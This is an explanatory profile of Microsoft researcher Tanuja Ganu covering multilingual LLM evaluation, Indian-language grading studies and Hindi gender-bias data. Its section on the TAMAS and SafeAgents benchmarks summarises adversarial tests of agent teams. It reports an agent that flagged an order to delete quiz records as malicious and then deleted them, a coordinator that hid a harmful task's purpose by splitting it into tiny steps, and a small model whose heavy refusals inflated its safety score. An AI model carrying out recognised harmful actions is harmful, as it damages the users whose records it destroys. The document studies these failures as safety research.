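# Tanuja Ganu on multilingual LLM evaluation and responsible AI for India

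## Who Tanuja Ganu is and what she argues

Tanuja Ganu is a computer engineer and a Director of Research Engineering at Microsoft Research India in Bengaluru. Much of her recent work concerns large language models (LLMs) and the people who use them in languages other than English. LLMs, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. Ganu co-authored MEGA, an early large test of these models outside English, and helped lead the work that put an AI lesson-planning assistant into Indian government schools.

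Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. If the items are in English, a Marathi speaker can conclude very little from a high score. The problem is worst for low-resource languages, which have little digital text or labelled data, however many people speak them. Many of these are languages of the Global South, the lower- and middle-income countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. People there may use AI on a cheap phone, in a language nobody has tested it in. Ganu sees this as an engineering problem as much as a linguistic one, and her career partly explains why.

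### From power grids to language models

Ganu grew up in a small town about 400 kilometres south of Mumbai. In IBM Research's *The energy to innovate* (2014), she recalled that power cuts were so common that she studied for exams by candlelight and learned as a child to save cooking and cleaning for when there was electricity. She earned a master's degree in computer science, specialising in machine learning, at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore and joined IBM Research India as an engineer in 2011.

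Her first project there was nPlug, a device that sits between the wall socket and an appliance such as a water heater. It senses the voltage and frequency of the line, infers from them when demand is at its peak, and runs the appliance at another time, within deadlines the owner sets. Ganu, Seetharam and colleagues (2013), in *nPlug*, argued that Indian conditions favour cheap devices that depend as little as possible on existing infrastructure, so theirs needed no communication network and no change to the appliance or the grid. The headline number, a cut in peak load of up to 45%, came from simulations of thousands of plugs. By 2014 the team had tried prototypes in real settings but had run no large pilot. (A later guest post by Ganu on Cisco's blog attaches the 45% to the prototypes, which is more than they could have shown.)

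In the same post she wrote that she "wanted to go beyond research" and build things that could last in commercial use. So she co-founded DataGlen and served as its chief technology officer. The company's software monitored equipment such as solar plants, forecasting output and flagging parts likely to fail. According to her current Microsoft Research profile, the software covered more than 800 megawatts on three continents.

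At Microsoft she went on to lead the center for Societal impact through Cloud and Artificial Intelligence (SCAI), which tries out research ideas beyond the laboratory with charities, universities and startups. In the Microsoft Research podcast *Evaluating and validating research that aspires to societal impact* (2020), she described how SCAI worked and introduced herself as "not a full-time researcher" but an engineer by training. SCAI's first call for proposals drew more than 150 applications. A project had to interest researchers and address a significant problem that could scale. It also needed a credible partner who knew the field, a rigorous plan for evaluating its impact, and a way to leave SCAI within two or three years, for instance as an independent organisation or as open-source code.

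Ganu began working on low-resource languages well before ChatGPT, through one of those projects. Her colleagues Kalika Bali and Monojit Choudhury had started Interactive Neural Machine Translation, a tool for human translators. Ganu noted that the world has more than 7,000 spoken languages and that commercial translation covers perhaps 100 of them. The tool starts with a model trained on whatever small dataset is available and offers suggestions while a person translates. The finished translations then become training data for a better model. Partners included a publisher of children's books and a group that wanted to try the tool for Tigrinya, an Ethiopian language.

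When asked how SCAI measured success, Ganu said that no single set of metrics fitted every project and that the aim was to find out whether a technology helped people with a specific problem. That is reasonable for a centre working on both road safety and translation, but it makes the results hard to compare. Her examples in the podcast were mostly about how much the technology was used. For example, an automated driving test system was handling dozens of tests a day at an office in Dehradun, with "very encouraging" feedback, but she gave no figure for whether it had made roads safer.

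The reasoning behind nPlug recurs in what she says about AI, though it's easy to overstate the continuity of a career in hindsight. Centralised control of electricity demand worked, but it needed expensive communication and computing equipment, so she concluded that it was impractical for developing countries. An AI system that needs a fast connection and a good laptop has the same defect. Testing the model alone would not reveal it, which is one reason for an engineer with this background to care so much about deployment.

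### Four challenges

Ganu set out her position most fully on a Microsoft Research Forum panel on June 4, 2024, which appears in Microsoft Research's *Generative AI for Global Impact* (2024). She started from optimism. Generative AI was already making programmers and office workers more productive, she said, so the natural next question was how to extend it to everyone else. She then named four challenges:

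- Systems should work across thousands of languages, and they should preserve the cultural nuances of the communities that speak them.
- They have to cope with existing infrastructure and incomes. For much of the Global South that means low-end phones, weak or intermittent networks and little money to spend.
- People differ in literacy, and disabilities create different access needs.
- Developers need to revisit the principles of responsible AI and safe deployment for these varied users, and expand them to include equity, access and inclusion. She called this one "overarching".

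Her example of the cultural part was a school lesson on a balanced diet, which in Karnataka ought to mention local food such as ragi mudde, a dish made from finger millet. A model can write grammatical Kannada and still leave this out. She said part of the difficulty is that such knowledge is implicit and undocumented, so developers can't just download it. They have to gather it with the communities concerned, and she wanted underserved users involved from the design stage. Much of the written material that does exist was never digital, a problem she said recurs in education, health care and agriculture.

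She also asked whether smaller language models, or combinations of small and large ones, could handle some tasks, with the large models kept for complex ones. This question follows from the second challenge, since a smaller model costs less to run and may fit on cheaper hardware. She called for collaboration among experts from several disciplines, user communities, researchers and policymakers.

Other panelists supplied most of the supporting evidence, though some of their points are often attributed to Microsoft in general. Sunayana Sitaram, a researcher in the same laboratory as Ganu, argued that model builders disadvantage some languages through technical choices as well as through lack of data, and that without good evaluation "we don't even know how well these models work" across languages. Daniela Massiceti, who studies AI for people with disabilities, reported that three large training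 datasets contained few or no images of objects such as guide canes and Braille displays. Her finding directly supports Ganu's third challenge. The host, Jacki O'Neill of Microsoft Research Africa, made the bluntest case for work across disciplines, saying that machine learning engineers and researchers cannot solve the problem on their own. Ganu framed the discussion around four challenges, but she offered no measurements for them and did not rank them.

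### Safety or access?

If safety means stopping a system from producing or doing something harmful, then the challenges of infrastructure and income concern access instead, as do literacy and disability for the most part. A teacher whose phone cannot load an app gets no benefit from it, but the app has not harmed her. Only the fourth challenge concerns safety by name, and Ganu asked how to expand these principles. On the panel she did not say what the expanded principles would require, or what a developer should do when two of them conflict. Her one concrete safeguard was the expert in the loop, a qualified person who can check and override the output.

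Language affects both equity and safety. A model that is poor at Telugu gives Telugu speakers worse answers, and a developer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests in English can't assume that it will refuse them in Telugu. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a study of safety behaviour in English and five Indic languages, describes a persistent gap between the languages that safety research covers and those that deployed models serve. It cites work on twelve Indic languages in which models' safety judgments changed sharply between translations of the same content. Ganu's wider definition therefore seems right for language, because equity is part of safety when a model protects speakers of one language less than speakers of another.

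Defining "responsible AI" broadly enough to include dropped connections also carries a risk. Everyone notices a dropped connection, but a subtly dangerous medical answer in Kannada may go unnoticed for months. The two failures need different tests, and an organisation that groups both under "responsible AI" could make good progress on the first while neglecting the second. Nothing Ganu said implies that it should neglect the second.

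In the 2020 podcast and on the 2024 panel, Ganu did not discuss catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes vast harm or escapes human control. She also took no position on regulation, and mentioned policymakers only among the people researchers should work with. Her remarks therefore don't show what she thinks about either subject.

### Testing teams of AI agents

Ganu's stated interests have changed since the panel. An earlier Microsoft Research profile listed applied AI and "AI for Social Good". The current one lists, in order, models that handle images as well as text, AI agents, and deployment at population scale. An agent is an LLM that can plan and use software tools, so it can send a message or change a record instead of only writing about it. In a multi-agent system, several agents divide up a task. Her interest in agents brings her closer to safety in the narrow sense, because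 it raises the question of whether a hostile party can get such a system to do harm.

In November 2025 she and four researchers from the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad published a benchmark for this, *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), on which she was the last-named author. The researchers built teams of four agents for each of five fields: education, law, finance, health care and news. They ran 300 hostile test cases and 100 harmless tasks, using ten LLMs and several ways of organising the team. In some designs a coordinator hands out the work; in others the agents take fixed turns or pass the task to one another. They judged the results using an LLM evaluator (a model that scores other models' output) and checks on which tools the agents had used.

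A system that does nothing is perfectly safe, so the benchmark also has a combined measure, the Effective Robustness Score. The published numbers match the harmonic mean of a safety score S and the percentage P of harmless tasks completed:

ERS = 2SP / (S + P)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. In one fixed-turn design, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite scored 54 for safety but completed only 17% of the harmless tasks, for a combined score of 26. GPT-4o under a coordinator scored lower on safety, at 37, but completed 79% of the harmless tasks, for a combined score of 50.

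Safety scores were low overall, with no system reaching 55 out of 100 except one model in one software framework. Agents sometimes recognised a request as harmful and carried it out anyway. One flagged an instruction to delete all quiz records as potentially malicious, then deleted them. These models are now several generations old, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

Kavathekar and colleagues report that teams built with the CrewAI framework were safer than those built with AutoGen. But the CrewAI averages, 37 with a coordinator and 36 without, were raised considerably by one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 77 and 91, largely because it refused so much. Across the six other models that ran in both frameworks, the coordinator designs score about the same, at roughly 30 for CrewAI and 31 for AutoGen. In the fixed-turn designs, CrewAI still leads by roughly 27 to 21.

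The same results are relevant to Ganu's call for smaller models. The benchmark tests Qwen3 at two sizes, 8 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The smaller model had the better safety score in three of five arrangements, but it completed fewer harmless tasks in four of the five, in one case by 24 percentage points. Here, using the smaller model reduced usefulness more than safety, though the comparison covers only one model family.

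A companion project, SafeAgents, examines where the defences of a team of AI agents fail. Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025), with Ganu among the nine authors, tested five team designs on four existing safety datasets in *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*. Earlier measures mostly recorded whether the system carried out the harmful task, but theirs also records which part of the team objected, if any did, and whether the rest took notice. They found that a coordinator that hands out only tiny steps can hide a task's purpose from the agents doing it, leaving them no grounds to refuse. Simple changes to the agents' instructions helped significantly.

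The main TAMAS results compare teams with other teams, so they don't show how much of this danger comes from using a team at all. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) compared teams with single agents and found the teams more vulnerable in most configurations, often by a wide margin. No design was safest everywhere, which is another reason not to choose a framework based on the TAMAS averages.

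Neither of Ganu's two agent papers lists language as a variable, which is odd given the rest of her work. Such testing was possible at the time, since *MAPS* (2025), a benchmark another group released six months before TAMAS, tests agents' performance and security in eleven languages, although it translates only the user's request and leaves the agents' documents and tools in English. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents in ten languages besides English. Every agent did worse in those languages than in English, by 8.8 to 18.4 points on the share of tasks solved within three attempts, and larger models did not close the gap. That study measured competence, so it doesn't show whether a team of agents is also easier to misuse in Kannada than in English.

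## MEGA and the measurement of language models beyond English

By early 2023 people were trying ChatGPT in many languages, with mixed results, but most large studies of generative models still used only English. *MEGA* (Multilingual Evaluation of Generative AI; Ahuja, Diddee and colleagues, 2023) tested the same models on the same tasks in 70 languages. Ganu was one of its twelve authors. At a seminar in June 2023, Ahuja and colleagues named Sunayana Sitaram as the project's lead. The scores are out of date because the models are several generations old, but anyone who tests a model in Tamil or Yoruba still faces the same difficulties.

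### What the team tested

The team gathered 16 existing datasets. Most involved classifying sentences or answering questions about a passage. Others involved labelling parts of speech, finding names or summarising an article, and two dealt with gender bias and toxic comments.

XNLI is typical of the datasets. Each item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the model has to decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Random guessing would get about a third of the items right. IndicXNLI is the same test translated into 11 Indian languages.

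Three of the LLMs came from OpenAI: text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. The fourth was BLOOMZ, a model with 176 billion parameters trained on 46 human languages. The team compared them with an older kind of model that needs further training, or fine-tuning, for each task. The best of these was TULRv6, and for Indian languages the team added MuRIL, trained on 16 of them. Accuracy on XNLI, in per cent, came out as follows:

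| Model | English | Hindi | Urdu | Average of 15 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TULRv6 (fine-tuned) | 93.3 | 86.2 | 82.7 | 88.8 |
| GPT-4 | 84.9 | 72.0 | 68.1 | 75.4 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76.2 | 55.5 | 49.1 | 62.1 |
| text-davinci-003 | 79.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 | 59.3 |
| BLOOMZ | 67.5 | 56.8 | 50.0 | 54.2 |

GPT-4 narrowed the gap between English and Hindi to about 13 points, from about 21 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, but it trailed TULRv6 in every language. The comparison somewhat favors TULRv6, which was trained on the task in English, while the LLMs were given only a handful of examples. On XCOPA, a test of everyday cause and effect, GPT-4 beat TULRv6 89.7 to 82.2.

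The results for Indian languages were mixed too. On IndicXNLI, MuRIL averaged 72.4, against 66.8 for GPT-4, 50.7 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 49.6 for text-davinci-003. (The breakdown by language puts MuRIL's average at 76.0, which makes its lead larger.) The May 2023 preprint had no GPT-4 scores for this test, so quoting it makes the LLMs look worse than the final version does. On IndicQA, which has questions about Wikipedia passages on Indian culture and history, GPT-4 scored 55.0 and MuRIL 47.7. But GPT-4's scores ranged from 75.2 in Hindi to 29.9 in Odia, so its average is a poor guide to its performance in Odia.

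### How the prompts worked

An LLM can pick up a task from a few solved examples in its prompt, without any further training. Ahuja and colleagues built every prompt to the same pattern:

prompt = I + T(x₁) + V(y₁) + … + T(xₖ) + V(yₖ) + T(x_test)

The plus sign joins pieces of text. I is an instruction describing the task, and T is a template that turns a test item x into readable text. V, the verbalizer, turns the correct label y into a word. For XNLI, the template prints the premise, then the hypothesis, then "True, False, or Neither?", and the verbalizer turns the label "entailment" into "True". The prompt ends with the new item, unanswered. Prompts usually included eight examples (k = 8), or four when the passages were long.

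The team compared three ways of handling the language of the examples and the test item:

- In monolingual prompting, both are in the language under test.
- In cross-lingual prompting, the examples are in English and the test item stays in its own language.
- In translate-test, the examples are in English, and Microsoft's Bing Translator puts the test item into English as well.

Cross-lingual prompting worked about as well as monolingual prompting for text-davinci-003 but often worked worse for GPT-3.5-Turbo. When given English examples and an item in Quechua or Haitian Creole, GPT-3.5-Turbo often replied that the premise was not in a language it understood. It almost never did so when the examples were in the same language as the item. The model evidently had some ability in these languages that it did not show when given English examples, so a low score is hard to interpret.

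The instruction and template were in English throughout. When the team machine-translated them, text-davinci-003's accuracy on IndicXNLI dropped from 49.6 to 38.7. Poor translation probably explains part of the drop. For a related test in Marathi, Ahuja and colleagues report that the translator swapped the premise and the hypothesis, which ruins the item because "she is playing the violin" implies "she is making music" but the reverse doesn't hold. (The corrected Marathi printed beside the faulty version has the two in the same order, so the example doesn't show the swap clearly.) They recommend that a native speaker check every translated prompt.

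MEGA also chose each template by its performance on English data and used it for every language, because tuning 70 sets of prompts would have cost too much. Some of the gap it measured may therefore come from prompts that suit English.

### Is it enough to translate everything into English?

If a model is good at English and translation takes little effort, a developer could translate Telugu input into English, an approach called translate-test, instead of doing the harder work of making the model good at Telugu.

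Translation helped the older models a lot. It raised text-davinci-003's score on IndicXNLI from 49.6 to 62.4. On a test of choosing the right ending for a story, it raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy in Burmese from 57.2 to 88.6. It helped GPT-4 less, though GPT-4's accuracy in Burmese still rose from 77.6 to 93.2. In Swahili, translation lowered GPT-4's XCOPA score from 94.4 to 83.4.

Even where translation helped, a large gap with English could remain. Translation raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's XNLI accuracy in Urdu from 49.1 to 54.0, closing less than a fifth of the gap to its English score of 76.2.

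Ahuja and colleagues also worried that translation errors would carry through to the answer, and that a system working only in English would miss whatever knowledge the other language encodes about local culture and people. They compared this loss to what disappears when a language dies. Developers would also have to rethink safety filters, since they would need to add them at the translation stage.

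MEGA can't show how serious the loss of local knowledge is. IndicXNLI began as English sentences, so translating it back into English returns something close to the original, with little local content to lose. IndicQA would have been a better test, but the team didn't run translate-test on it because the answers have to match words in the original passage. The measured gains therefore probably overstate the benefit of translation, since a farmer's question in Kannada about a local crop is harder to translate than a sentence that started out in English.

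### Why Tamil runs out of room

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often shorter than a word. A tokenizer's fertility for a language is the average number of tokens it produces per word. A tokenizer built mostly from English text keeps common English words whole but splits words in other languages into fragments. In MEGA, OpenAI's tokenizer had a fertility of about 10 for Tamil and Malayalam.

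This matters because a model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once. The limit for text-davinci-003 was 4,096. Assuming an illustrative fertility of 1.3 for English, that is about 3,150 English words, compared with about 410 Tamil words. A question-answering prompt with four examples and a test item has to include five passages, which leaves about 630 words per passage in English and 82 in Tamil, before counting the instruction.

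On IndicQA, text-davinci-003 scored 8.4, while GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had a context window of 16,000 tokens, scored 38.6. Ahuja and colleagues attribute the difference to the steps needed to fit the prompts into text-davinci-003's smaller window. The limit on output length also affected the summarization scores, because it suited English but cut off replies in some low-resource languages.

Longer windows ease this problem, but a service that charges by the token still charges more for Tamil, nearly eight times as much per word as for English at these fertilities. The difference for a whole message is smaller, since one Tamil word often translates to several English ones. It could still determine whether the users Ganu has in mind, who have little money, use the service at all.

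Languages with high fertility, meaning the tokenizer splits their words into many pieces, tended to score lower on several tests. On XQuAD, a question-answering set, both reported correlations are stronger than −0.8. On TyDiQA, a similar set, neither correlation is significant. It's hard to say how much of this the tokenizer causes, because high-fertility languages also tend to be scarce in the training data.

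### Gender and toxicity

The gender test, WinoMT, has 3,888 English sentences, balanced between men and women and between stereotypical and non-stereotypical roles. The model translates each sentence into another language, and a program checks whether the translation gives the person the right gender. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy ranged from 41% in Russian to 61% in Arabic. It beat BLOOMZ and the commercial translation systems in four of the eight languages, though the commercial translations came from a 2019 study. In Hebrew, its score was 41 points higher when the role fitted the stereotype than when it didn't.

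The models had to decide whether online comments in six languages were toxic. GPT-3.5-Turbo was right 79% of the time and text-davinci-003 82%, while Google's PaLM 2 reached 89% without any examples. Translating the comments into English first cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy to 75%, which supports the team's worry about safety filters.

Neither test included an Indian language. This is MEGA's biggest omission for readers interested in responsible AI in India, and it left gender bias in Hindi to later work.

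### Old questions and missing languages

If a test's questions were in a model's training data, the model may score well from memory. To check for this contamination, Ahuja and colleagues tested the models' knowledge of each dataset and looked at whether the test data was online and when it was released. They concluded that most of the datasets were very likely contaminated. The exceptions were the toxicity test and the datasets that mix two languages in one sentence, along with IndicQA and the story-ending test, where they only weakly suspected contamination. GPT-4's win over MuRIL on IndicQA is therefore one of the more trustworthy results in MEGA, and its XNLI scores are among the less trustworthy.

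The other limitation was language coverage. Few multilingual benchmarks included African languages or the Indigenous languages of the Americas, so a team relying on existing datasets could do little to add them.

Several of Ganu's colleagues then extended the benchmark without her. *MEGAVERSE* (Ahuja, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023), presented at a 2024 conference, covered 22 datasets and 83 languages. It added nine text models, including Google's Gemini Pro and PaLM 2 and several smaller open-weight models. (Its first author is Sanchit Ahuja; MEGA's is Kabir Ahuja.)

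The new datasets addressed some of the objections to MEGA. AfriQA covers ten African languages, and IN22 tests translation to and from Indian languages, using material that includes Indian news and law. In MaRVL, the model sees two pictures and must decide whether a statement about them, in a language such as Tamil or Swahili, is true. Native speakers chose the concepts and images, so the content did not start out in English. But the team ran Belebele, a reading test, in only 22 of its 122 languages, and none of those 22 was Indian.

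Larger models did better, most clearly in low-resource languages, and GPT-4 beat PaLM 2 and Gemini Pro on more datasets than it lost. Meta's Llama 2 scored zero in every language on IndicXNLI and IndicQA, which suggests that it produced no usable answers, since even random guessing gets some items right. MuRIL still led on IndicXNLI. Every LLM translated better from Indian languages into English than the reverse, so a model may understand a question in Kannada but struggle to answer in Kannada.

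MEGAVERSE also included a fuller study of contamination, which found that several models had probably seen the benchmarks. The problem remains because later models may train on any public test, which makes it unclear whether a higher score reflects better ability or exposure to the test.

### Choosing a method for each question

MEGA showed that the best prompting method varied with the language and the model. A follow-up paper, *Bridging the Language Gap* (Kumar, Balloli and colleagues, 2023), introduced software that chooses the method separately for each question. Ganu was one of the paper's eight authors, and it was first called LEAP.

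Their system used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches relevant passages from a chosen collection and gives them to the LLM with the request. It finds the passages with an embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A small neural network picks the combination of prompting method, embedding model and LLM. It learns which combination to pick from questions with known answers and can keep learning in use, and none of this requires retraining the LLM.

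The prompting methods included monolingual prompting, translate-test, and translating into a related language with more data and then back. The third method is close to MEGA's suggestion of translating into a language other than English, but on IndicQA it did worse than translating into English with all three LLMs tested. The remaining two methods merged the answers from the others, which means paying for several model calls.

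Kumar and colleagues had to deal with the scoring before they could compare methods. The usual score counts the words that an answer shares with a single reference answer. One Marathi question asks which organisation ran India's first Moon mission. The reference answer is "ISRO" with a Marathi case ending attached, so a model that answered "ISRO" without the ending scored zero. The team used GPT-4 to accept other correct answers, and checked its judgments against those of native speakers on 100 questions. The old score differed from the human one by 25% on average, and the new one reduced that difference by 30%, to about 17%.

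Changing the scoring method reversed the result on translation. With GPT-4 Turbo on IndicQA, monolingual prompting scored 0.51 and translate-test 0.36 under the old method, but 0.71 and 0.80 under the new one. An answer translated into English and back may well be correct but worded differently, which lowers its score under the old method. Claims that translation helps or hurts are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how answers were scored.

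Kumar and colleagues also conclude that GPT-3.5 Turbo was about as good as GPT-4 Turbo once the scoring was fairer. I would be cautious here: the

 two models' new scores are identical to two decimal places for all five methods, which looks more like a slip in the table than a finding.

A better embedding model raised GPT-4 Turbo from 0.51 to 0.58 on the old score, but only from 0.80 to 0.82 on the new one. Across 18 languages, the full system improved on existing LLMs by 10 to 15%. It also scored more than four times as high as models that other developers had fine-tuned for particular languages. The fourfold figure mostly reflects how weak those models were. The 10 to 15% gain is more informative, and useful to a developer who can't afford to train a model.

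### The gap in 2026

No single chart can show the progress since MEGA because the newer studies use different tests. A gap between English and other languages remains in their results, including those of Caciolai and colleagues, who tested AI agents.

Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested grammar, a more basic skill, in 101 languages. Each item pairs a correct sentence with one with a single wrong ending, as in "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". The model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. They grouped the languages by how much text each has in a large archive of web pages, and averaged the scores of the largest models from six families with downloadable weights.

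Before any chatbot training, these models scored 98% on basic grammar in the seven languages with the most text, 94% in the next group, 83% in the group that includes Gujarati, and 65% in the group with the least text. The 65% overstates the harm to living speakers because that group includes ancient languages such as Gothic and Hittite. The strongest closed models might also do better. Still, the gap in basic grammar has almost closed for languages with plenty of text but remains wide for those with very little.

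Training the models to follow instructions, which happens before people use them as chatbots, made their grammar worse in every group. The languages with the least text lost 2.8 points and those with the most lost 3.3. But the first group had scored only about 15 points above chance, so it lost 18% of that margin, compared with 7% for the second.

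## Human and machine evaluators in Indian languages, and gender bias in Hindi

A benchmark works best when each question has one right answer. If someone asks in Kannada how to control diabetes without tablets, there are many acceptable answers, and no answer key can cover them all. Native speakers can judge the answers, but this takes time and money, and they can be hard to recruit. An LLM evaluator is fast and cheap, but it is likely to be least reliable in low-resource languages, where human graders are often scarce.

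Ganu's colleagues studied this problem in the papers below. She did not co-author any of them, but several people who did, including Sunayana Sitaram and Kalika Bali, worked with her on MEGA. The results matter for Project VeLLM, the programme on multilingual LLMs that she helped lead.

### An evaluator that rarely gives low marks

In *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (2023), Hada, Gumma and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores with more than 20,000 human judgements. The texts came from a writing application that drafted documents, continued passages and wrote summaries. Three people scored each text from 0 to 2 on how natural it sounded, the quality of its content and how well it did the task. They also checked for offensive content and invented facts.

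The abstract gives the number of languages as eight, but the paper lists nine: English, French, German, Spanish, Italian, Brazilian Portuguese, Czech, Chinese and Japanese. None is Indian, and all have far more digital text than Odia or Assamese, so the study probably understates the difficulty in India.

GPT-4 and the human graders both gave most texts a 2, but GPT-4 kept giving 2s when the humans disagreed with one another or gave a lower score. In English, GPT-4's agreement with the human majority was 0.97, compared with 0.98 among the humans, where 1 is perfect agreement. In Japanese, the figures were 0.78 and 0.91. The writing application also ran on GPT-4, which may partly explain GPT-4's higher scores.

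Hada and colleagues also shuffled 10% of the words in each text to see whether GPT-4 would lower its score for naturalness. It never did so for documents drafted from a prompt in Chinese and Japanese. They suggest that GPT-4 may be less sensitive in these languages, or that their word order is flexible. The second explanation is weak because Chinese relies heavily on word order and Japanese particles must follow the right noun.

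Scoring one quality at a time helped a little, but adding solved examples to the prompt made no significant difference. Hada and colleagues recommend calibrating an LLM evaluator against native speakers' judgements in each language before relying on it in that language.

### When 90% agreement means nothing

Suppose two graders independently call 90% of answers good. Both will say "good" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both will say "bad" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). They agree on 82% of the answers by chance alone. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

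κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If they agree 82% of the time, kappa is 0. If they agree 91% of the time, it is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. If a program that labels everything good replaces one grader, it agrees with the remaining grader 90% of the time, but chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is 0 again.

Kappa can mislead in the other direction. If both graders called only half the answers good, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 91% agreement would give a kappa of 0.82. Hada and colleagues relied mainly on raw agreement because their data was so lopsided. They acknowledge that, as a result, they can't tell how much of GPT-4's agreement with people came from its tendency to give high marks.

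### Pariksha: ten Indian languages

The comparison in *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) covered Hindi, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam, Kannada, Marathi, Odia, Bengali, Gujarati and Punjabi. The graders worked for Karya, an Indian company that offers paid digital work with a focus on rural and marginalised communities. Karya's staff helped write the questions and trained the graders, who worked on smartphones and earned 10 rupees per item, or about 120 rupees an hour.

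The human and machine evaluators graded answers in two ways. In pairwise comparison, a grader sees two answers to the same question, without the models' names, and picks the better one or declares a tie. The results give each model an Elo rating, as in chess, where a 100-point lead means roughly a 64% chance of winning. In direct scoring, the grader sees one answer and gives it up to 2 points for language, 2 for handling the task, and 1 for not inventing facts.

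The study covered 30 models, with 21,690 comparisons and 8,640 direct scores. Three workers judged each item, for about 90,000 human evaluations, and GPT-4 judged each item once, for about 30,000. (The first release of *PARIKSHA*, also by Watts, Gumma and colleagues, reported 29 models and 50,000 LLM evaluations.) All of these judgements used the same 200 questions, 20 per language, which is enough to study graders but gives weak evidence about which model is best in a single language such as Odia.

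Half of the questions were about local culture. One asked why, in Telugu tradition, a woman's parents pay for the birth of her first child. Average kappa was as follows:

| Questions | Pairwise: people with people | Pairwise: people with GPT-4 | Direct: people with people | Direct: people with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Cultural | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
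| Other | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

GPT-4 was nearly as good as another person at choosing between two answers about health or finance, but much worse at scoring a single answer about culture.

People and GPT-4 agreed more closely on the rankings of models than on individual judgements. Watts and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average tau for pairwise comparison was 0.76, so people and GPT-4 put about 88% of pairs of models in the same order. In Marathi tau was 0.82, even though agreement on individual comparisons was very low. Errors on single answers can cancel out over hundreds of comparisons, so an evaluator may rank models well in Marathi and still be a poor judge of whether a particular answer is fit to send.

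When human graders found invented facts in both answers, GPT-4 picked a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for people. It also ranked its own model 1.4 places higher than people did, the largest such rise among 11 models. People were slightly more biased towards longer answers than GPT-4 was.

The safety test had no human graders, because the team did not want to expose Karya's workers to toxic text. GPT-4 judged the models' Hindi output instead, alongside a list of banned words that missed many cases. The ethical reason is good, but it meant nobody checked GPT-4's judgments on the task where a missed problem could do the most harm.

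### Gender bias in Hindi

Human judgement can break down as well. Hada, Diddee and colleagues (2024), in *Akal Badi ya Bias*, found this when they tried to collect biased Hindi sentences, which researchers need in order to test models for gender bias. (The title puns on a proverb that asks whether wisdom or a buffalo is greater.)

Hindi marks gender where English does not. For "I go", a man says "main jaata hoon" and a woman says "main jaati hoon". But Hindi uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so a bias test that swaps the two doesn't work in Hindi. A feminine ending also usually reflects ordinary grammar rather than prejudice. *Investigating Cross-Linguistic Gender Bias in Hindi-English Across Domains* (2021) raised the question of how to measure bias in such languages, given that most of the research was on English.

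Hada and colleagues tried several methods that researchers had developed for English or Chinese, then read samples of what came back:

| Source | Method | Sentences read | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi news and web text | Find sentences close in meaning to biased English ones | 200 | 20% |
| English bias dataset | Machine translation | 100 | 24% |
| Chinese bias dataset | Machine translation | 100 | 33% |
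| YouTube comments | Classifier trained on Chinese | 100 | 36% |
| YouTube comments | Scorer trained on English | 100 | 21% |
| Hindi tweets and transcripts | Search for adjectives associated with women | 400 | 0–3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Generate new sentences | 1,800 | 92% |

The 92% isn't comparable with the rest because the readers only removed generated sentences that made no sense in India and did not check whether the others were biased. The generated sentences were in English, and their themes were repetitive, with little specific to Indian life.

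The classifier was 81% accurate on its own Chinese test data, but when the team read YouTube comments it had flagged, nearly two thirds were not biased. Translation made sentences stiff or meaningless. For example, it turned "teacher" into the formal "adhyapak", though Hindi speakers commonly say "teacher". Hada and colleagues mostly blame translation, unfamiliar kinds of text and the models' lack of cultural knowledge. Grammar may have contributed to the failure of the adjective search, since many Hindi adjectives take a feminine ending and a model could treat them as "female" for that reason alone. The team did not test this.

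They then held a workshop in Lucknow with the Milaan Foundation, a charity that works on women's empowerment. The participants were 14 women aged 18 to 24, most of them university students. Discussing bias was difficult from the start because Hindi has no exact word for it, and the usual substitutes mean discrimination, favouritism or exclusion. Games worked better than definitions. When the women made up stories about two frogs, they tended to call the female one "afraid" or "weak" and the male one "brave" or "curious", though some also called him "stupid". By the end the group was too tired to settle on a shared definition, but it had produced more than 80 distinct sentences showing bias in everyday life, and these were more closely tied to the women's own experience than anything automatic methods had supplied.

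The second field study, in rural Kannauj, went badly. Fifteen women from low-income backgrounds used Karya's app to pick the most and least biased sentences from groups of four. GPT-3.5 had generated the sentences, and people had translated them into Hindi. Agreement between the women was about 0.08, close to random, and rose only to 0.11 after the team removed answers given in under 30 seconds. In 30% of cases, a woman picked the same sentence as both most and least biased, compared with the 25% expected from random choice.

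These women's results may reflect problems with the training and the sentences rather than an inability to recognise bias. Most told the team that they had not understood the online training, and many found the Hindi too formal. A later review found that about 30% of the sentences did not fit life in rural India, including some about cowboys, dating or Thanksgiving. The same method had worked with urban graders in an earlier study. Karya's workers also did much better on Pariksha's simpler task of choosing between two answers, though the two studies are too different to compare closely.

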